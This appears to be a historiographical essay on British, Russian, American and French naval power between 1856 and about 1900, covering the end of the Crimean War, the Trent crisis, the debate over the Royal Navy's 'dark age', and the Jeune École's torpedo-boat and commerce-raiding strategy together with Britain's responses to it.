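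Prince Vorontsov, who had governed the Caucasus, warned that Russia could lose the Crimea, the Caucasus, Finland and Poland. Count Kiselev, another minister, agreed that these provinces were insecure because Russia had acquired them too recently to absorb them. He expected Poland to revolt if allied troops came near. Baron Meyendorff, a former ambassador to Vienna, reported that the finance minister expected another year of war to bankrupt Russia. Meyendorff argued that an immediate peace would be only a truce, after which Russia could recover, but that two more years of fighting might cripple it for fifty years.

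The war minister also had a memorandum by General Dmitry Milyutin on the army's condition. Of the million muskets in store at the start of the war, 90,000 remained, and the reserve of field guns had fallen from 1,656 to 253. There was enough lead for only half the bullets needed for 1856. Serfdom made it hard to replace the men, because landowners' farms depended on the peasants whom the army conscripted. Baumgart does not know exactly how Milyutin's figures affected the meeting, but they could not have encouraged anyone there. On 16 January Russia accepted the terms in full.

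In Baumgart's account of the speeches, nobody discussed an attack on Kronstadt. This counts against Andrew Lambert's argument, especially as Nesselrode did describe the campaigns he expected in the south. But Rath points out that the advisers did not mention the fall of Sevastopol either, which counts equally against the view that the siege alone decided the matter. The advisers also lived in St Petersburg and hardly needed reminding of the enemy fleet in the Baltic. An encyclopedia article, *Paris, Congress and Treaty of 1856*, does list among the reasons for the decision new French naval guns that might pierce Kronstadt's walls.

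The dangers involving Finland and Sweden depended more clearly on the navy. Russia was unlikely to lose Finland unless the allies could land troops there, and Sweden would not have risked joining them without a friendly fleet in the Baltic. Sea power therefore weakened Russia's diplomatic position as well as threatening its ports. Baumgart thinks it pointless to rank Russia's reasons for making peace, because any one of them was serious enough to justify it. He is probably right, which makes it hard to accept that either the blockade or the threat to Kronstadt won the war by itself.

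The terms were also fairly mild. Russia lost its Black Sea fleet, part of Bessarabia and the right to fortify the Åland Islands, but it kept Finland, Poland and the Caucasus. Shirogorov (2025), in *Technology, operations, and strategy in the Crimean War, 1853–1856*, judges that none of the belligerents gained its objectives. This slightly understates the result for Britain, which had wanted Russian warships off the Black Sea and achieved that until 1870.

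### The *Trent* and the plans for war with the Union

Britain displayed the unused Baltic flotilla at Spithead on 23 April 1856, in a mock attack on Southsea Castle. Andrew Lambert thinks the American guests were meant to imagine New York in the castle's place. Five years later Britain came close to war with the United States.

On 8 November 1861, seven months into the American Civil War, a Union warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* near Cuba and seized two Confederate envoys bound for Europe. Palmerston's government demanded their release and an apology. It sent more than 10,000 soldiers to Canada and banned the export of saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder that the Union bought from British India. In late December Abraham Lincoln's government agreed to free the envoys.

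Britain forced Lincoln to back down in the Trent affair, but its demand was small. He had to give up two men whose capture was legally doubtful, at a time when he needed every soldier against the South. Britain might not have been able to force a larger concession from him, such as accepting Confederate independence.

Kenneth Bourne, a historian of British foreign policy, wrote a 1961 article on the British preparations that dealt mainly with the defence of Canada, where the outlook was poor. The British had no yards on the Great Lakes that could build ironclads, and ice closed the rivers and canals in winter. Bourne thought that Britain's position at sea was "by no means so bad", and he cited a contemporary estimate that Vice-Admiral Sir Alexander Milne, who commanded in North American waters, had 1,273 guns. But he conceded that the Union's new ironclads might later have done great damage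 to a close blockade by the older British frigates.

Fuller, who quotes these passages, objects that many of Milne's guns were old and that his biggest ships were the wrong kind. The 101-gun *Conqueror* ran aground in the Bahamas on 13 December 1861 and became a total loss. Milne asked for shallow-draught paddle steamers like those the Union was using. A few months later he wrote that if his ships of the line were "cut up into small vessels, they would be of use to me". As they were, he thought them good only for show, well away from the new American ironclads.

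### Fuller and Andrew Lambert on American waters

Fuller first argues that Britain was unwilling to mobilise for a major war, while the Union had already mobilised. Officers who inspected Canada's defences asked for dockyards, roads and a canal to bring warships to the Great Lakes. Gladstone, then Chancellor, balked at the initial cost of £1 million and feared committing Britain to a position it might be unable or unwilling to hold.

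He also argues that the empire and France tied down too much of the navy. Even the ships Britain could spare would have had to work from poor bases. Halifax, in Nova Scotia, was nearly 600 miles from New York, and Bermuda was more than 700 from Hampton Roads in Virginia. Coal had to come 2,800 miles from Britain to Halifax, or 3,400 to Bermuda. During the *Trent* crisis the Admiralty rushed more than 10,000 tons of coal to Bermuda and the West Indies. Neither base could repair a large fleet, and the *Warrior* was too big for the dock at Bermuda.

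Finally, Fuller argues that Britain had built the wrong ironclads. The *Warrior* was an ocean-going ship that needed deep water. The *Monitor*, which the Union launched after about 100 days' work, had an armoured hull that barely rose above the water and two heavy guns in a revolving turret. At Hampton Roads, on 9 March 1862, it fought the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* to a draw, a day after the *Virginia* had destroyed two wooden frigates. The Union then built many more of these ships, known as monitors. They performed poorly at sea, and the original sank in a storm that December, but in harbours and rivers they could fight close to friendly forts. The forts had 15-inch guns that fired shot weighing about 450 pounds. By early 1863 Admiral Robinson considered the Americans "practically unassailable in their own waters".

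Andrew Lambert answers that such assessments leave out most of the force Britain would have sent. In passages that Fuller quotes to dispute them, Lambert writes that Britain had over 200 gunboats, mortar vessels, ironclads and support ships suitable for attacking coasts, and "the power to inflict fatal damage on the Union". He also describes Bermuda as a well-defended imperial fortress, but Fuller replies that the history Lambert cites for this calls the dockyard's defences second-rate and its guns inferior to those of foreign warships.

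The gunboats were weaker than their number suggests. British yards had built many of them from unseasoned timber for the attack on Kronstadt, and Rath notes that the navy had to scrap the Crimean War gunboats within a decade. Other gunboats had crossed the oceans to fight in China, so Britain could have sent at least some to America. But when gunboats attacked the Taku forts in northern China in 1859, Chinese guns sank several and drove off the rest.

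The Civil War tested ships against American forts, with mixed results. In April 1862 a Union fleet of wooden steamers ran past two forts on the Mississippi and captured New Orleans, although its larger ships had struggled to cross the sandbar at the river mouth. A year later, Confederate forts at Charleston repelled nine Union ironclads, most of them monitors. A British fleet might have got into some Northern harbour, but it could not have counted on doing so, and it would have been operating much farther from home than the Union fleets were.

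Andrew Lambert's case is strongest for the winter of the *Trent* crisis, when the Union had no monitors in service and its harbours were less well prepared. Fuller notes that even then, Lambert accepts, the navy hoped for little more than a blockade. Fuller is more convincing about attacks on Northern ports from the spring of 1862 onward. His claim that naval weakness was the critical reason Palmerston refused to intervene that autumn is less convincing. The war secretary did warn the cabinet about American ironclads, but Palmerston also wanted to see who was winning on land, and the Confederate army had just retreated from Maryland.

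Fuller's argument also barely covers what Britain might have done without entering a Northern harbour. The Union was blockading the South with ships spread thinly along hundreds of miles of coast, many of them converted merchantmen. A British fleet could have attacked them in the open sea, where monitors were least useful, and reopened Southern ports to weapons imports and cotton exports. This would not have defeated the Union directly, but it might have helped the Confederacy survive.

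### Distance, allies and shallow water

Kronstadt was about half as far from the British dockyards as New York was, and a fleet in the Baltic could anchor close to its targets. But distance weakened the allies even against Russia. When they reached the Pacific port of Petropavlovsk in 1855, the Russians had gone. The Russian squadron then escaped into the Amur river, whose entrance the allied officers could not find.

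Britain relied on a French army for most of the fighting in the Crimea. Against the Union, Britain would have had the Confederate army, which was large but already fully occupied, and would have had to defend Canada's long land frontier. Fuller suspects that France would have welcomed British losses at sea. France did have more ironclads than Britain for part of the Civil War, but it supported Britain over the *Trent*, and in 1862 Napoleon III proposed that the two countries mediate together. France would probably have stayed friendly during a short war, but Britain could not have counted on it to send soldiers.

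Shallow water was an obstacle in both places, but the Union could respond to it better than Russia could. The Russian fleet stayed in port while Britain spent two years building gunboats and mortar vessels, and Russian industry could not even replace the army's muskets. The Union had the workshops to build coastal warships locally, as quickly as Britain could and at lower cost. A British threat to return the next year with better ships was therefore much more frightening to Russia than to the Union.

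The Union could also strike back at sea. Russia had chosen not to license privateers (privately owned ships that attack enemy trade), but the United States had refused to sign the 1856 agreement banning them. Britain had the world's largest merchant fleet, so it had the most to lose from attacks on trade. The *Alabama*, a Confederate raider built in Britain, showed how much harm one fast steamer could do to American shipping. After the Treaty of Washington in 1871, Britain paid the United States $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other Confederate cruisers.

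## Whether the Royal Navy was neglected between 1869 and 1885

While Britain was settling the *Alabama* claims, its navy was entering what several historians have called a dark age. Parkinson (2008) explains in *The Evolution of Technology and Ships in the 'Dark Ages'* that they disagree about when it began and what caused it. Oscar Parkes, a historian of British battleships, dated it from 1873 to 1883 and blamed extreme cost-cutting and a First Lord who cared more about farming than about the navy. Rodger dated it from 1869 to 1885 and blamed a badly organised Admiralty. Stanley Sandler, who studied ship design, thought every later battleship descended from the *Devastation* of about 1870, which had turrets and no sails. He thought Britain then strayed from this line of design until it began the *Admiral* class in the early 1880s.

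According to *Lord Northbrook's 1885 Response to William T. Stead's Criticisms of Naval Preparedness* (2024), Parkes took his verdict on Lord Northbrook, First Lord from 1880 to 1885, and much of its wording from the memoirs of Sir John Briggs. Briggs, a former chief clerk of the Admiralty, had accused Northbrook of caring more about low naval estimates than a strong fleet. But Briggs retired ten years before Northbrook took office, and historians have long known that his memoirs are partisan and full of errors.

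The spending figures do not support Briggs either. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, Northbrook told the Lords in December 1884 that yearly spending on shipbuilding had risen from £3.1 million to £3.9 million in four years. Over the same period, yearly construction of armoured ships had grown from under 8,000 tons to more than 12,000. Northbrook was defending himself, but he was quoting sums that Parliament had voted and could check.

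Total naval spending, including guns, was about £11.5 million in 1883–84, close to the average naval estimates of 1859 to 1865. British overseas trade roughly doubled between 1860 and 1890, so the navy of the early 1880s had much more trade to protect for a similar sum. Even so, it was not severely underfunded, and the charge of parsimony fits the years after 1868 better.

### Childers and the Admiralty

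Gladstone made Hugh Childers First Lord in December 1868, with orders to reform the Admiralty and cut its spending. The Admiralty already had serious faults, which Rodger (1974), in *Naval Policy and Cruiser Design, 1863-1890*, traces to Sir James Graham's reforms of 1832. Graham had put each naval officer on the Admiralty board in charge of a department but had given him no staff of officers to help run it. These "naval lords" spent their days on trivial matters. One claimed to have spent almost all of his first nine months on whether boys in training ships should have pewter spoons, now that the board allowed them treacle with their pudding.

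Childers wanted one person to answer for each decision. From January 1869 the First Naval Lord was responsible for the men and the Controller for the ships and equipment, and each usually reported to Childers alone. The full board met briefly once a week to approve orders. Its members often learned what Childers had decided only after he had acted. Rodger argues that they lost their last regular chance to discuss policy together.

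In September 1870 the new battleship *Captain* capsized off Cape Finisterre, in north-west Spain, and nearly 500 men died. Its designer, Captain Cowper Coles, had combined heavy gun turrets with a full set of masts and sails, and the finished ship floated two feet deeper than he had planned. Coles and Childers's son both drowned. Under his own rules Childers was responsible for sending the ship to sea, but he published a minute blaming Admiral Robinson, the Controller, and Edward Reed, the former chief constructor, although both had disliked the design. He issued it in the name of the whole board before the First Naval Lord had seen it. Gladstone dismissed Robinson, and Childers, whose health had broken down, resigned in March 1871.

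The *Captain* disaster is weaker evidence against Childers's system than it looks, because the previous board had ordered the ship under political pressure and nobody at the Admiralty, including Robinson, had realised that it was unsafe. The quarrel afterwards does show that "personal responsibility" meant little when the First Lord refused to accept it.

George Goschen, the next First Lord, introduced daily meetings in 1872, but these did not solve the problem. Admiral Milne, who had commanded in North American waters during the *Trent* crisis, was now the senior naval lord. In 1873 he complained that he made decisions in a hurry, with "no one to consult with", and that his naval colleagues might never hear what he had decided. His letters are among the best evidence for Rodger's case, because he was describing his own working day without hindsight.

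Childers also cut the overseas squadrons by 5,000 men. He had some military reason for this, since many of their small gunboats would have been almost useless in a war with another navy. But Rodger finds that the cuts did not fall mainly on the gunboats, and the government kept the savings instead of spending them on better ships.

Childers's reform of retirement worked much better. He set an age limit for every rank and raised pensions, which removed many officers who had little hope of employment and made room for younger ones. Rodger thinks the navy benefited most in the 1890s, when a generation of able officers who owed their early promotion to Childers reached high rank.

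### Planning without a war

About thirty naval officers sat on the Board of Admiralty between 1866 and 1890, and none had fought in an important naval battle. They had bombarded forts, chased slavers and led landing parties. The Admiralty had no staff to study naval war for them.

Rodger sees the results in the Navy's plans for distant waters. If war came, each overseas squadron was to assemble, sail to the enemy's local base and blockade or capture it. But the Pacific squadron's base, at Esquimalt in British Columbia, was more than 4,000 miles from the French base at Papeete in Tahiti. Many of the squadron's ships were usually off South America, 6,000 miles from Esquimalt. They were also slow and carried too little coal for long voyages. They might have needed months to assemble, while faster French ships could have attacked them one at a time or gone after merchant ships.

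The Admiralty also lacked a plan for its cruisers. It built the *Inconstant*, launched in 1868, to answer a new class of fast American cruisers, and for years afterwards designed many others in response to particular foreign ships. It had not agreed on how many cruisers it needed or what they should do together. New engines and materials therefore shaped the fleet more than strategy did. The *Iris*, a steel ship begun in 1875, reached 17.5 knots, but the *Comus*, begun a year later, reached only 13. A slow ship could be useful in peacetime for showing the flag on a distant station, but it could neither catch a fast enemy nor escape from one.

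Yet Rodger also argues that the navy recovered, reforming itself without the shock of a defeat, and that middle-ranking and junior officers were mainly responsible. They read, wrote and argued about strategy at the Royal United Service Institution, a military society in London. The Admiralty was slow to follow them, but it set up a small Foreign Intelligence Committee in 1882. By the end of the decade it had accepted much of the officers' thinking, partly under political pressure, and its new cruisers were fast and shared one basic design. Rodger suspects that this uniformity was partly luck, because a single type of armoured deck happened to suit cruisers of every size at the time.

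If the Admiralty lost the ability to review policy in 1832, as his evidence suggests, the fault was much older than the dark age. Yet the same department overtook France in the ironclad race of the 1860s. Childers may have made the organisation worse, but a badly organised Admiralty could evidently still win a building race when it had money, good shipyards and a forceful Controller.

### Beeler's answer to the critics

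John Beeler (1997), in *British Naval Policy in the Gladstone-Disraeli Era, 1866-1880*, rejects much of the view that this period was a dark age for the navy. He attributes its bad reputation partly to the influence of Mahan, whose first famous book appeared in 1890, and partly to the very different conditions of the 1890s. By then Britain faced stronger rivals than it had in the 1870s, and naval writers expected a large battle fleet with a clear strategy for using it.

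This objection applies to part of Rodger's argument. He openly assumes that the strategic lessons of earlier and later wars applied equally to the Victorians, whether or not they knew it. He may be right about the danger to trade, but no war between 1869 and 1885 tested the assumption. Milne's complaints are harder to dismiss as hindsight. Beeler is also kinder to Childers, and *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* describes Beeler's book as an attempt to rehabilitate Childers.

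Beeler also thinks it made sense to build slowly while designs were changing so fast. Beeler's earlier dissertation, *Steaming Erratically Towards the Dreadnought* (1991), describes the years from 1866 to 1880 as arguably the period of greatest technological uncertainty. In the two decades after 1860, the battle fleet went from wooden ships with smoothbore guns to steel-hulled ones with armour and breech-loading rifles. A government that ordered a large fleet might find most of it out of date a few years later.

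Northbrook made this argument to the Lords in 1884. He recalled that in 1859 the Admiralty had rushed to build wooden steam battleships, and that ironclads had superseded them before half were complete. He then asked what critics would say if he had ordered ten ships like the *Collingwood* in 1880. He said it was still a good ship, but its guns weighed 43 tons while other battleships now carried guns of more than 100 tons, and no naval officer would recommend building another.

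Uncertainty about design is a reasonable excuse for ordering few ships, but a poor one for failing to arm them. W. H. Smith, a former First Lord, said in 1884 that he had approved the drawings for the 43-ton gun in 1879 and that the gun was still unfinished. The following March, in Hansard's *Question Observations*, a peer complained that official returns listed the battleship *Colossus* as finished when it had no guns. The Admiralty could also have appointed a few officers to plan for war despite changing technology, at very little cost.

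Parkinson disputes the idea that design stood still. He argues that the 1870s and early 1880s produced much of the technology that later made the *Dreadnought* possible, especially in steel and electricity. He also dates a change in strategic thinking from the 1878 crisis with Russia and the royal commission on imperial defence that followed. His argument about technology is a good answer to Sandler, since a navy can make important advances in materials and engines while its battleships look like a series of unrelated experiments. It is a weaker answer to Rodger, who agrees that the technology advanced quickly but complains that nobody was directing it.

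Beeler's most important answer to the critics is that, whatever was wrong with the British fleet, the others were in a worse state. His 1992 article "A One Power Standard?" compared Britain with its rivals between 1860 and 1880. Rasor notes that these included Italy, Austria, Prussia and the United States as well as the older challengers. The article's title contrasts with the Admiralty's traditional aim of matching two powers. In December 1884, in Hansard's *Motion for a Paper*, the Admiralty minister Sir Thomas Brassey described how little most of the other navies were building. The United States had practically stopped making ironclads, and Germany and Austria were making very few. Brassey credited Russia and Germany with one completed first-class ironclad each and Italy with two, which left France as the main rival.

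### British and French ironclads in 1884

In March 1884 an official return listed 62 British ironclads. An opposition member, whose speech is in Hansard, thought the number absurd. The return included seven unfinished ships, several fit only for harbours, and the *Waterwitch*, which had never done more than five or six knots at sea and which the navy had never trusted out of sight of land. After these and other deductions he counted 38. France had 64 ironclads by a method as generous as the return's. He reduced the French total to 35 at one point in his speech and 29 at another, mainly by leaving out wooden ships.

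The government replied that 18 British ironclads were at sea or could be within a few weeks. The return showed 28 armoured ships in commission, so the count of 18 must have been stricter or left out some of the ships abroad. Either way, far fewer than 62 could have fought a sudden war in Europe.

In December the Admiralty published its own comparison, which it said gave France the benefit of the doubt. The table shows it alongside the March figures.

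| Ironclads counted in 1884 | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| All ships listed, March | 62 | 64 |
| Fit for service according to the opposition critic, March | 38 | 29 or 35 |
| Admiralty total, December | 46 | 31 |
| Modern ships in the Admiralty total | 30 | 19 |
| Nearly obsolete ships in the Admiralty total | 16 | 12 |

Britain therefore had about 1.6 modern ironclads for every French one, and about 1.65 times the tonnage (210,430 against 127,828). But not all of these ships were ready. Northbrook told the Lords that the figures covered ships "actually built", while Brassey told the Commons that they included ships due for completion in 1885.

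Brassey also named the most important ships. He counted five large British turret ships against three French equivalents, and 18 good but older British ships against nine French ones. Three of the 18, the *Shannon*, *Nelson* and *Northampton*, were really armoured cruisers, and the *Shannon* could barely exceed 12 knots. Two of the French nine, the *Bayard* and *Turenne*, were likewise built for distant stations. Without these five ships, Britain still led 20 to 10.

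The condition of the hulls also favoured Britain. Eight of the nine older French ships had wooden hulls, and Northbrook thought such ships would be worthless after about 20 years. The *Warrior*'s iron hull was nearly as sound as when it was new. Northbrook accepted that France was building mainly to replace its rotting ships, not to overtake Britain. Guns, however, favoured France, because most British ironclads still had muzzle-loaders while the French had long used breech-loaders.

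France also had slightly more ironclads under construction, but that was because its ships stayed much longer in the yards. Britain had begun two for every French one over the previous four years. Brassey put the average building time at seven and a half years for 15 French ships and four years and eight months for 12 British ones. Both averages relied on expected completion dates, and Smith pointed out that the British *Conqueror*, begun in 1879, was still unfinished. But even a former French navy minister thought his country's ironclads took about ten years to build.

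Britain looks weaker against two powers combined. The opposition critic counted 38 British ironclads against 43 for France and Italy, 29 of them French and 14 Italian. He said less about why France and Italy would fight on the same side. They had quarrelled over Tunisia in 1881, and Italy had allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary the next year. Britain could fall short of the two-power yardstick in this comparison without being in much danger.

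Smaller craft were a clearer weakness. Brassey admitted that Britain had done little about torpedo vessels compared with some foreign navies. After Stead's *What is the Truth about the Navy?* began a press campaign in September, the government asked for about £3.1 million to order extra ships from private yards. The money would buy only one battleship, but five armoured cruisers, ten scouts, two torpedo rams and 30 torpedo boats.

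### Neglect and supremacy

Rodger and Beeler can both be right, because they judge the navy by different standards. Rodger finds it poorly prepared compared with what a well-run Admiralty could have achieved, while Beeler finds it strong enough compared with the fleets it might have had to fight. The ship counts for 1884 support Beeler on battleships, but they can't be used to test Rodger's criticism, because they don't show whether anyone had a sensible plan for using the ships.

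A neglected navy can still be supreme if it has no serious competitor. After 1871 France had to rebuild its army and replace a fleet of decaying wooden ironclads, and it took years longer than Britain to finish a battleship. That gave the Admiralty time to correct its mistakes. If France had built faster, British shipyards could have built more ships in response, as they had in the 1860s. But more ships would not have made up for the navy's lack of trained planners, which a sudden war would have exposed within weeks.

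## The French plan to beat Britain with torpedo boats and commerce raiders

In 1884, while the Admiralty was comparing ironclads, a group of French officers and journalists argued that ironclads would not decide the next war with Britain. The group became known as the Jeune École, or "young school", because many of its members were junior officers impatient with their admirals. Its leader, Théophile Aube, was nearly sixty and had spent much of his career in the colonies, including as governor of Martinique. He had also commanded troops on land in 1871. The journalist Gabriel Charmes did the most to publicise his ideas.

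Colonial rivalry made a war with Britain possible, and because France put its army first after 1871, a cheap way of fighting at sea was very attractive. Breemer describes a forerunner from the 1820s, when the artillery officer Henri-Joseph Paixhans wanted small steamers with shell-firing guns to destroy ships of the line. He expected crews of 30 to 50 inexperienced men to cancel Britain's advantage in trained sailors. But Breemer notes that small steamers proved no cheaper and had a greater need for experienced crews than sailing ships did.

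The self-propelled torpedo revived French hopes of beating Britain at sea. Madsen (2021), in *French Torpedo Development before 1914*, explains that the weapon ran on compressed air and had an advertised range of about 400 metres in good conditions. France began making its own in 1873, under an agreement with the British inventor Robert Whitehead. Small boats armed with torpedoes had some success in the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78 and against China in 1884, but mostly against ships at anchor in sheltered water.

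### Why the weaker fleet should refuse battle

Aube set out his argument in an 1882 article, reprinted in *Les larmes de nos souverains*, an anthology of French naval thought (Boulard, Bouzoumita and colleagues, 2014). He began with most admirals' belief that the armoured battleship was the only real fighting ship. He reasoned that if two fleets had ships of equal quality, the larger would win. Both governments would know the numbers when war began, so the smaller fleet would expect to lose and stay in port. There would then be no battles, and naval war would cease to exist. Aube called this conclusion absurd and took it as proof that the starting assumption was false.

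This argument is weak, because a naval war does not end when one side refuses to fight. The larger fleet can still blockade ports and carry armies. The larger fleet also does not always win a battle. At Lissa in 1866, an Austrian fleet with seven ironclads beat an Italian one with twelve. But Aube's practical advice depended only on the more modest claim that France would be unwise to risk its smaller fleet in a battle with Britain.

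According to Canuel (2018), in *From a Prestige Fleet to the Jeune Ecole*, the French naval captain Baron Richild Grivel had already advised France in 1869 to attack trade in a war with Britain but to fight fleet battles against weaker navies. France would therefore have needed battleships as well as raiders. Aube eventually proposed commerce raiding against strong and weak navies alike, which removed much of the reason for keeping a battle fleet.

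Aube also thought the battleship was badly designed for its job. It combined heavy guns, a ram, torpedoes and speed in one hull, whereas industry got more from its workers by dividing their labour. He imagined a ramming ship, four torpedo boats and a vessel with one very heavy gun, all faster than the battleship, attacking it together, and doubted that it could survive.

### Breaking a close blockade

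In Napoleon's time, British frigates had watched the French ports closely, and usually only storms drove them away. Aube argued that steamers could slip out much more easily. He also pointed out that ironclads took longer to build than a war was likely to last, so Britain would have to blockade France with the ships it already had. If France spread its fleet among many ports, Britain would have to divide its own.

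French gunboats, rams and torpedo boats would then attack the weakened blockading squadrons. Aube called these craft "naval dust" and compared them to skirmishers who cover the advance of an army. The small craft would push the blockaders out to sea, and the French ironclads would follow the small craft out. France could also keep building small craft during the war.

In this version, torpedo boats supported the battle fleet and worked close to home. Aube admitted that their value on the high seas was questionable, and claimed growing superiority for them only in calm water. By 1885 he gave them a much larger role. He called war between battle fleets an anachronism and described a torpedo boat, with two officers and twelve men, following a passenger liner while staying out of sight. If the boat announced itself, one shell from the liner could sink it, so it would wait for night and sink the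 liner without warning, with several hundred people on board. Aube accepted that this would be an atrocity, but he thought the laws of war were a fiction that favoured the strong.

Madsen distinguishes Admiral Aube, who wanted cruisers to attack trade and torpedo boats mainly to defend the coast, from the journalist Charmes, who wanted the boats to hunt warships and merchantmen independently. Monaque (1995) likewise describes Charmes, in the title of *Gabriel Charmes*, as an enthusiastic but sometimes unfaithful propagandist for Aube. Charmes devoted a book to independent torpedo boats and the future of the navy, *Les torpilleurs autonomes et l'avenir de la marine* (1885). But Aube's liner passage appeared the same year, and by then the two men differed little on this point. Giving the boats this wider role weakened the plan, because a boat that could threaten a blockader a few miles from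 Cherbourg might be useless in the middle of the Atlantic.

### Insurance as a weapon

The cruisers were supposed to hurt Britain by driving up the price of insurance. Grivel had contrasted the Royal Navy's 20,000 guns with the 50,000 merchant ships on which British prosperity depended. He expected attacks on these ships to raise rates until, after two or three years, nobody would entrust goods to them. Aube went further and asked what would remain of England once its commerce was destroyed.

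A raider could in theory stop far more voyages than it intercepted. If a merchant expected to make £800 on a cargo worth £10,000, any extra premium above 8 per cent would wipe out the profit, even if the ship was very likely to arrive. The raiders therefore needed to frighten insurers and shipowners rather than sink most of the merchant fleet.

The American Civil War had shown that this could happen. Boulard and colleagues put the Union's merchant fleet at 2.5 million tons, of which Confederate raiders captured only 105,000, about 4 per cent. But panic and soaring premiums led owners to move another 775,000 tons to neutral flags, almost a third of the fleet and more than seven times the tonnage captured.

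The Union nevertheless won the war. Its shipowners suffered, but foreign ships could carry its goods. Britain was more vulnerable, since it imported much of its food and its merchant fleet was too big for neutrals to replace quickly. But a government can insure ships itself when private insurers panic, as the British government did in August 1914. Grivel's two or three years was also a long time for France to keep cruisers supplied with coal while losing its own overseas trade.

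### The price of a torpedo boat

Aube put the price of the newest battleships at 15 to 24 million francs, or about £600,000 to £960,000. A French torpedo boat of the mid-1880s cost roughly 250,000 francs, or about £10,000. The price of one battleship would therefore buy 60 to 96 torpedo boats.

Suppose that France lost every boat that attacked. The exchange would still cost France less than Britain as long as

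boats lost for each battleship sunk × price of a boat < price of a battleship.

France could lose 59 torpedo boats to sink one battleship costing 15 million francs and still lose slightly less money than Britain. This is why the torpedo looked so promising even to people who expected most attacks to fail.

The comparison leaves out much of the cost. At Aube's figure of 14 men per boat, sixty boats needed 840 men, more than a typical battleship. They also needed harbours, torpedo stores and mother ships if they were to work away from the coast. Madsen reports that inspections of the coastal flotillas found glaring faults in equipment and training, and that the older torpedoes endangered the men handling them.

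The two kinds of ship also did different work. Sixty torpedo boats might have kept British battleships away from Cherbourg at night, but they could not have escorted an army to Algeria or protected French merchant ships in the Indian Ocean. They were a cheap means of sea denial near the French coast. Britain needed control of long sea routes, which cost far more and which no number of torpedo boats could have given France.

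### Aube at the ministry, 1886 to 1887

Aube became navy minister in January 1886 and stopped work on four battleships. According to Canuel, he wanted instead to build 16 cruisers, 100 ordinary torpedo boats, 20 larger ones to fight enemy torpedo boats, 50 small gunboats and three armoured mother ships. Aube sent the battle fleet to Toulon to face Italy, based the commerce raiders at Brest, and kept older torpedo craft and coast defence ships at Cherbourg. He also wanted a major base at Bizerte in Tunisia and coaling stations in the colonies.

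The small gunboats soon disappointed him. Navypedia's *GABRIEL CHARMES gunboat (1887)* describes the only one of its class, a 73-ton vessel with a single 139 mm gun, a top speed of 19 knots and a crew of 23. The boat was so light that it rolled too much to be a steady platform for so large a gun. MaritimeQuest's *Gabriel Charmes* (2019) mentions unconfirmed reports that the navy turned the boat into a torpedo boat in 1887.

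To his credit, Aube tested the torpedo boats at sea and let officers publish criticism of the results. He first sent boats from Cherbourg, Brest and Lorient round to Toulon in rough winter weather. In large manoeuvres that summer, they attacked the battleships of the main training squadron. Boulard and colleagues conclude that the boats were much too fragile to operate for long in the open sea.

Canuel finds the evidence more mixed. The boats were nimble enough to get within torpedo range of a battleship, but they could realistically stay at sea for only a few days. The organisers had made sure that the two sides met, so the exercise did not show whether torpedo boats could find a fleet that was trying to avoid them. It also did not properly test the defences a fleet might use. Aube had ordered a harder trial for the summer of 1887, in which groups of boats would try to intercept a fleet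 sailing from Toulon to Brest, but he left office in May and his successor cancelled it.

French policy then changed repeatedly. Aube's supporters had allied with radical politicians, and many senior officers had allied with the right, so a new government often meant a new kind of navy. France had twenty navy ministers between December 1887 and February 1906, about one every eleven months. The programme of 1890 called for 24 battleships and 220 small torpedo boats, among many other ships, which was more than French yards could build. It also left out Bizerte, the overseas coaling stations and the mother ships, which the boats needed to fight away from home.

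The plan against British trade was in even worse shape, because Aube had relied on cruisers fast enough to escape pursuit and France had barely any. By Canuel's account, only one French cruiser could make 18 knots in 1889, and the rest managed 14 at best.

The Fashoda crisis of 1898 exposed another weakness in the plan. A small French expedition had reached the upper Nile, a much larger British force confronted it, and both countries prepared for war. French torpedo boats could have raided the English coast, but they could not have stopped Britain supplying its soldiers through Egypt. Attacks on trade would have taken too long to help the expedition, and France withdrew. Two years later the French navy minister, Jean de Lanessan, obtained money for six battleships and five armoured cruisers, though he also ordered 112 torpedo boats and 26 submarines. Camille Pelletan, minister from 1902 to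 1905, then cancelled large ships and asked for more torpedo boats.

### The British answers

Britain never counted on the French torpedo boats being poor. British manoeuvres in 1888 supported part of Aube's argument, because ships escaped from two blockaded Irish harbours and raided the coast. Three admirals who studied the exercise advised that a blockading fleet needed at least five battleships for every three inside the port. In 1884, Britain's lead over France in modern ironclads had been slightly below that ratio.

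Battleships' heavy guns fired too slowly to stop torpedo boats at close range, so from the mid-1880s the navy fitted light quick-firing guns. A boat travelling at 20 knots took about two and a half minutes to get from 2,000 metres away to 400, close enough to fire an early torpedo. In that time, one quick-firing gun could fire about 50 shots, at 20 a minute. By 1892 French torpedoes could run more than 1,100 metres, which cut the approach to less than a minute and a half. At night, when most attacks were likely, the gunners might not see the boat until it was much closer.

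The navy also wanted ships that could chase torpedo boats away before they reached the battle fleet. It first built torpedo gunboats of 500 to 800 tons, starting with the *Rattlesnake* in 1886. These were useful in rough weather but usually too slow to catch torpedo boats. The torpedo boat destroyer, soon called the destroyer, was fast enough. The first, the *Havock*, reached about 26 knots in its 1893 trials, several knots faster than most French boats. It also carried torpedoes, so it could serve as a torpedo boat itself. By 1900 Britain had about a hundred destroyers built or under construction.

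Aube's plan depended on making Britain risk battleships against cheap torpedo boats. Destroyers largely removed this price advantage because they let Britain respond with fairly cheap boats of its own. The *Havock* cost about £36,000, more than three torpedo boats but a small fraction of a battleship. Britain's first 42 destroyers cost about £1.5 million, while the 220 small torpedo boats in the French plan of 1890 would have cost £2.2 million at £10,000 each.

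Britain relied on protected cruisers to defend its trade. These had a curved steel deck over their engines and magazines instead of heavy side armour. Rodger associates their "great age" with William White, who took charge of British warship design in 1885. The Naval Defence Act of 1889 paid for 42 cruisers and 18 torpedo gunboats as well as ten battleships. Raiders would find most of their victims where trade routes met, such as the western approach to the Channel, so many cruisers would patrol those places instead of following every merchant ship. Raiders also needed coal, and Britain held most of the convenient coaling stations.

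This defence had an obvious gap, since merchant ships would be alone between the patrolled areas. The risk from surface raiders was probably tolerable, because a cruiser in a quiet part of the ocean would not catch many ships. Patrols were much less useful against submarines, which could hide under water.

### A bad idea or a premature one?

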